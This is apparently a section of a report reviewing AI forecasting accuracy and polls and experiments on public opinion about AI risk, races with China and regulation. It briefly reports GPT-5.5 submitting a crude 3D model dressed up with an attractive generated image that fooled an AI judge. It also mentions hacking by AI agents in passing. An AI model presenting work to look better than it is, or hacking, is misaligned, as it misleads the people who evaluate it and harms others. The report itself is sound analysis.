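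Forecasts of specific test results were much more useful. Epoch AI compared the median answers to a survey about the end of 2025 with the actual results. Respondents expected AI to score 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7. They expected 60 per cent on simple computer tasks, and it scored 72.6. Their largest miss was on hacking exercises, where they expected 62 per cent and it scored 82. Their task was easier because they looked only about a year ahead and had recent scores to start from, but the Commission had the same advantages when it made its claim about "next year".

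*AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of researchers published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many readers thought it extravagant. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario had predicted. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this estimate to about 75 per cent, and Todd puts it at between 70 and 90 per cent. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario and so were grading their own work, but most of the numbers are public.

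An official could also have extended past trends, but this was difficult because AI had started to improve faster in 2024 and nobody knew whether that would last. Todd assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new, and progress was faster than he predicted. He also says he misread low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test is easy to dismiss, but a few more doublings lead quickly to high scores. Scores on the Remote Labor Index doubled about four times in 13 months. Someone who took the score of 2.5 per cent in October 2025 as a sign that automation was far away would have made the same mistake.

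Test scores can also mislead. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 scored 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent from the human judges. The AI judge missed faults that were visible only when the files were opened in professional software. In one case, GPT-5.5 had delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture made by an image generator. An official who relied on the automated score would have overestimated GPT-5.5's performance on the index nearly threefold.

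High scores are also a poor guide to AI's effect on the economy. AI went from solving a small fraction of FrontierMath to nearly all of it in under two years, without a large effect on GDP or employment. Most forecasters correctly expected no large economic effect, including many who badly underestimated the technology. Hong and her colleagues suggest that work which meets 65 per cent of an employer's requirements still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, so employers may see little benefit until AI can complete whole tasks. If so, the economic effects could arrive quite suddenly, and employment figures would give a finance ministry little warning. It would do better to follow tests of complete jobs, such as the Remote Labor Index, and to ask executives to predict the next results.

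## Surveys and experiments on public opinion

Executives and politicians make most of their claims about AI in public, so voters hear many of the same forecasts and warnings as officials do. Researchers have run few experiments on how a single message of this kind affects people. In most of them, the message made people a little more worried but did not change which policies they wanted.

### An experiment on the arms race

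Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, ran the most relevant experiment. They surveyed 2,000 Americans and began by telling all of them that "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race was starting, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for purposes such as surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons. About 500 people read nothing else. Each of the other three groups also read a short news article:

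- Nationalist: the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- Warning: the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- Common humanity: the same warning about war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

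Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

On average, people agreed weakly with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only -0.05, so many people saw no conflict between them. The article containing Musk's warning was the only one that clearly changed any answers. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but did not significantly increase support for cooperation.

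Zhang and Dafoe don't explain what the 27 per cent is a percentage of. It is probably a change in the average score on a scale of agreement, so it shouldn't be taken to mean that 27 in every 100 readers changed their minds. The effect could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and even if no article had a real effect, at least one comparison would look significant by the usual standard about a quarter of the time. The article quoting Musk had an effect and the one quoting Hawking did not, which is odd because both warned of war. Perhaps Hawking's more hopeful words softened the warning, or perhaps people cared who was speaking.

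The experiment can't measure the effect of race framing, because all four groups had just read that an arms race was beginning. If that increased support for military AI, comparing the groups would not reveal it. The nationalist article may have had no effect because its readers already knew its main point from the introduction.

### Warnings of catastrophe and early dates

After AI executives and scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction, some critics complained that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made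 people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about current harms, which still worried them much more.

That is good evidence that the critics are wrong about ordinary readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it does not show how such warnings affect institutions. A regulator with a fixed budget may have to choose between two concerns that a person can hold at once.

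Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who also worked on the arms-race experiment, tested how people respond to claims that human-level AI is near. They gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when it would arrive, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the survey took place in March 2024 and that the forecasts ranged from 2026 to 2060. People who read the earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. But they barely changed their minds about when job losses would come or whether the government should respond, for example by retraining workers, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

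This suggests that reading a forecast like Dario Amodei's, of powerful AI by 2026, does little to change people's opinions the first time. Years of hearing similar forecasts from famous people could have a larger effect, though people outside an experiment also hear from sceptics, which may cancel some of it.

Two pilot experiments asked people to imagine being the American president when China makes an AI breakthrough, and to decide whether to order a military strike. In one, with 42 readers of an online forum, those who had considered the scenario gave somewhat higher odds of later cooperation between the two countries. The other had 79 participants across two studies, one of which used the strike scenario, and neither study significantly changed attitudes to cooperation. With about 20 people in each group, a difference on a yes-or-no question must reach roughly 30 percentage points to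 be unlikely to be due to chance. Pilots of this size are useful for trying out a scenario before a larger study, but they provide almost no evidence about public opinion.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the Manhattan Project comparison. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. One group would read a proposal for "a Manhattan Project for AI", and another would read the same proposal but with the project called a federal research programme. A third version could leave out China. Until someone runs such an experiment, claims that the comparison excites or frightens the public are guesses.

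### What Americans want from a race with China

Americans' views on racing China to develop AI depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, shared a poll of 1,040 Americans with TIME. Large majorities in both parties rejected racing to be first. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a similar result from a 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters. Yet in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), most people thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

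Two polls from September 2026 covered the speed and safety of AI development. One is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults for the other. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the results, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds some detail about China.

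| Source and date of poll | What people had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | Take "a careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or move as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first | 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans preferred the careful approach |
| TIME, June 2024 | Use America's advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, or build it as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China | 50 per cent for stopping everyone, 23 per cent for building it |
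| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it for the United States to be the world's leader in AI? | 43 per cent extremely or very, 34 per cent somewhat, 22 per cent not too or not at all |
| Labow, September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64 per cent too fast, 8 per cent too slowly |
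| Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | How important is it for the government to compete with China on AI? | Slightly under half extremely or very |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86 per cent in favour, 9 per cent against |

The AI Policy Institute's first question paired caution with protection against terrorists and foreign enemies, so even someone very worried about China could easily choose the cautious option. The most popular answer to its second question was also based on the premise that the United States was ahead and would use its lead to stop everyone else. People who chose that answer rejected an all-out race but still cared who was winning.

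Pollsters with different sympathies can reach different conclusions. America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, asked people which was the greater danger, rapid AI development at home or the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI, and more people chose the second. The group concluded that the threat from China could soften support for restrictions, though it conceded that only a minority wanted rapid development.

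Questions are fairer when they state the downsides of each choice. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes one from April 2026, in which a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing America's lead. Pew's question mentioned no downsides, and AP-NORC's question about speed didn't mention China. Someone who wanted AI to develop more slowly with the United States still ahead could therefore tell Pew that American leadership is very important and tell AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast, without contradiction. Together, the polls suggest that most Americans would like their country to be ahead in AI but would not give up safety rules to get there.

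Many Americans also think their country is behind China in AI. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 per cent said the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Those who put China ahead are probably wrong, since the best American models are still slightly ahead. In an earlier survey by Zhang and Dafoe, which asked people to rate each country's AI research separately, 52 per cent rated China's above average or the best in the world, and 46 per cent said the same of America's.

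Democrats were more likely than Republicans to tell Pew that China was ahead (43 per cent to 30 per cent), but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34 per cent to 54 per cent). This suggests that race claims do not work by making people afraid of falling behind, since that fear should make those who think China is ahead the most eager to lead. Some Republicans may simply be agreeing with President Trump, who has made dominance in AI his policy, and others may have been hawkish about China all along. The difference by age was even larger than the difference by party: 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over gave leadership that much importance, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

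### How worried people are

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys to see how much the general mood depends on wording. It uses only surveys with random samples, because polls of people who sign up online can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, it got 3 per cent.

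The share of Americans who appeared optimistic about AI depended heavily on how the question was worded. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited, and let them answer that they felt both equally. 52 per cent were more concerned, 9 per cent were more excited and 37 per cent felt both equally. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55 per cent said more harm while 34 per cent said more good. Pessimists outnumbered optimists in all five surveys.

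In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Because the question asked what "could potentially" happen, someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred might reasonably be somewhat concerned. When Quinnipiac asked which danger worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting alone. That fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry most about more immediate harms.

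Few people want to end AI development altogether. Quinnipiac found that 47 per cent favour slowing it down and 30 per cent favour stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in much of the world. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries that Gallup surveyed, although people in Western countries were very worried.

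### Did executives cause the worry?

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) treats a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believe AI leaders' claims that the technology could destroy humanity. The timing makes this plausible, since The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) places a September poll "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". But the public had other reasons to worry that month, such as the hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents, which people could have read about without knowing of the executives' warnings.

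The longer record doesn't match the executives' claims very well. Pew Research Center has asked its question about concern and excitement since 2021:

| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the statement on extinction in May 2023, so either could explain it, as could ordinary news reports about cheating and job losses. Over the next three years, executives repeatedly predicted AGI within a few years and some warned of mass unemployment, but concern hardly changed. Perhaps their claims had already persuaded everyone they could, or using chatbots may have reassured some people while the forecasts frightened others. Because Pew asks about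 daily life, its question may also miss a growing fear of superintelligence.

In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026. Among conservatives, it went from 45 to 44 per cent. Executives' warnings reached both groups, so they alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. Trump's enthusiasm for AI probably reassured many conservatives and made some liberals more suspicious of it.

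Quinnipiac's two surveys in 2026 come closest to a before-and-after comparison. By the time of the second, Altman, Musk and Amodei had called for slower development, and the hacking was public. Yet 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. People could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about everyday uses.

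In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. People might still believe a warning from someone they distrust, especially if it seems to go against that person's interests. But many have evidence of their own, because they use the products. In Quinnipiac's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which people can judge without an executive's forecast.

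### Fear of AI and support for military AI

Someone who fears AI doesn't necessarily oppose an arms race. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. The survey covered six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they were lethal and how much the machine decided by itself. They ranged from software that advises commanders without any use of force to a weapon that kills with no human decision.

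People were generally willing to accept military AI, but support was lower for lethal uses and fell as machines took over more of the decisions. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. People who saw AI as risky were also more supportive, the opposite of what Jungherr and his co-authors had expected. One possible reason is that these people want their own army to have AI before an enemy does.

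This seems to conflict with Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, in which Musk's warning about an AI race reduced support for military investment. But Jungherr and his co-authors asked about the risks of AI in general, and a person who fears the technology may still think an arms race is the best protection. The newer study also reports only a correlation, so making people more afraid might not make them more supportive. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the 73 per cent who worry about human survival oppose racing.

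### Voters and governments

Under Trump, American policy has favoured speed over regulation, but in a 2025 Gallup survey 97 per cent of Americans said AI safety should be subject to rules, and 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test systems. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters chose mandatory standards over every alternative, though the institute was campaigning for caution. Labow found that 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI.

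Race framing may therefore work better on officials than on voters. The best evidence about what people want when they have to choose comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg used people's choices to work out how much each feature mattered.

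Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the gap for either of the other features. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety, and Lundgren and Tallberg judge that, of the approaches they compare, current American policy fits public preferences worst. The preference was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to rule out chance.

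They also found that people with high incomes, good educations and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. Pew similarly found that 50 per cent of graduates called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 39 per cent of people without a degree. Politicians and senior officials mostly come from this well-paid, educated group, so they may be more receptive to talk of a race than the average voter. But well-paid people may also like innovation because they own shares or use AI at work, and none of these respondents was responsible for national security.

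Voters agree with part of the argument about AI competition that officials are said to have accepted. More than three-quarters of Americans think leading in AI is at least somewhat important, and Republicans are keener on this than the rest of the country. In the 2024 poll, 63 per cent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14 per cent disagreed. Export controls are therefore popular, although deregulation is not. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans had no clear preference for international over national rules, and that Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

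Officials also disagree with one another. In 2025, almost every senator voted to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws, siding with the public and against the race argument.

Some officials make claims about a technological race without being persuaded by them, as Robert Cooper of DARPA did about Japan in the 1980s. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes this strategic use of the argument in both China and the United States. Opinion polls can't distinguish these officials from sincere believers, because pollsters don't question officials.

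Governments can ignore voters for reasons unrelated to framing. AI companies and investors have put large sums into politics, and voters who want stricter rules don't know whom to support. Labow reports that 23 per cent of Americans trust the Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trust neither party to do a good job. A politician who sides with the industry may therefore lose few votes.

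The polls show fairly clearly that most Americans still want safety rules despite the race argument. They are much weaker evidence that the argument has persuaded officials. A more direct test would repeat Zhang and Dafoe's experiment on legislators and their staff, with one group that reads nothing about a race.
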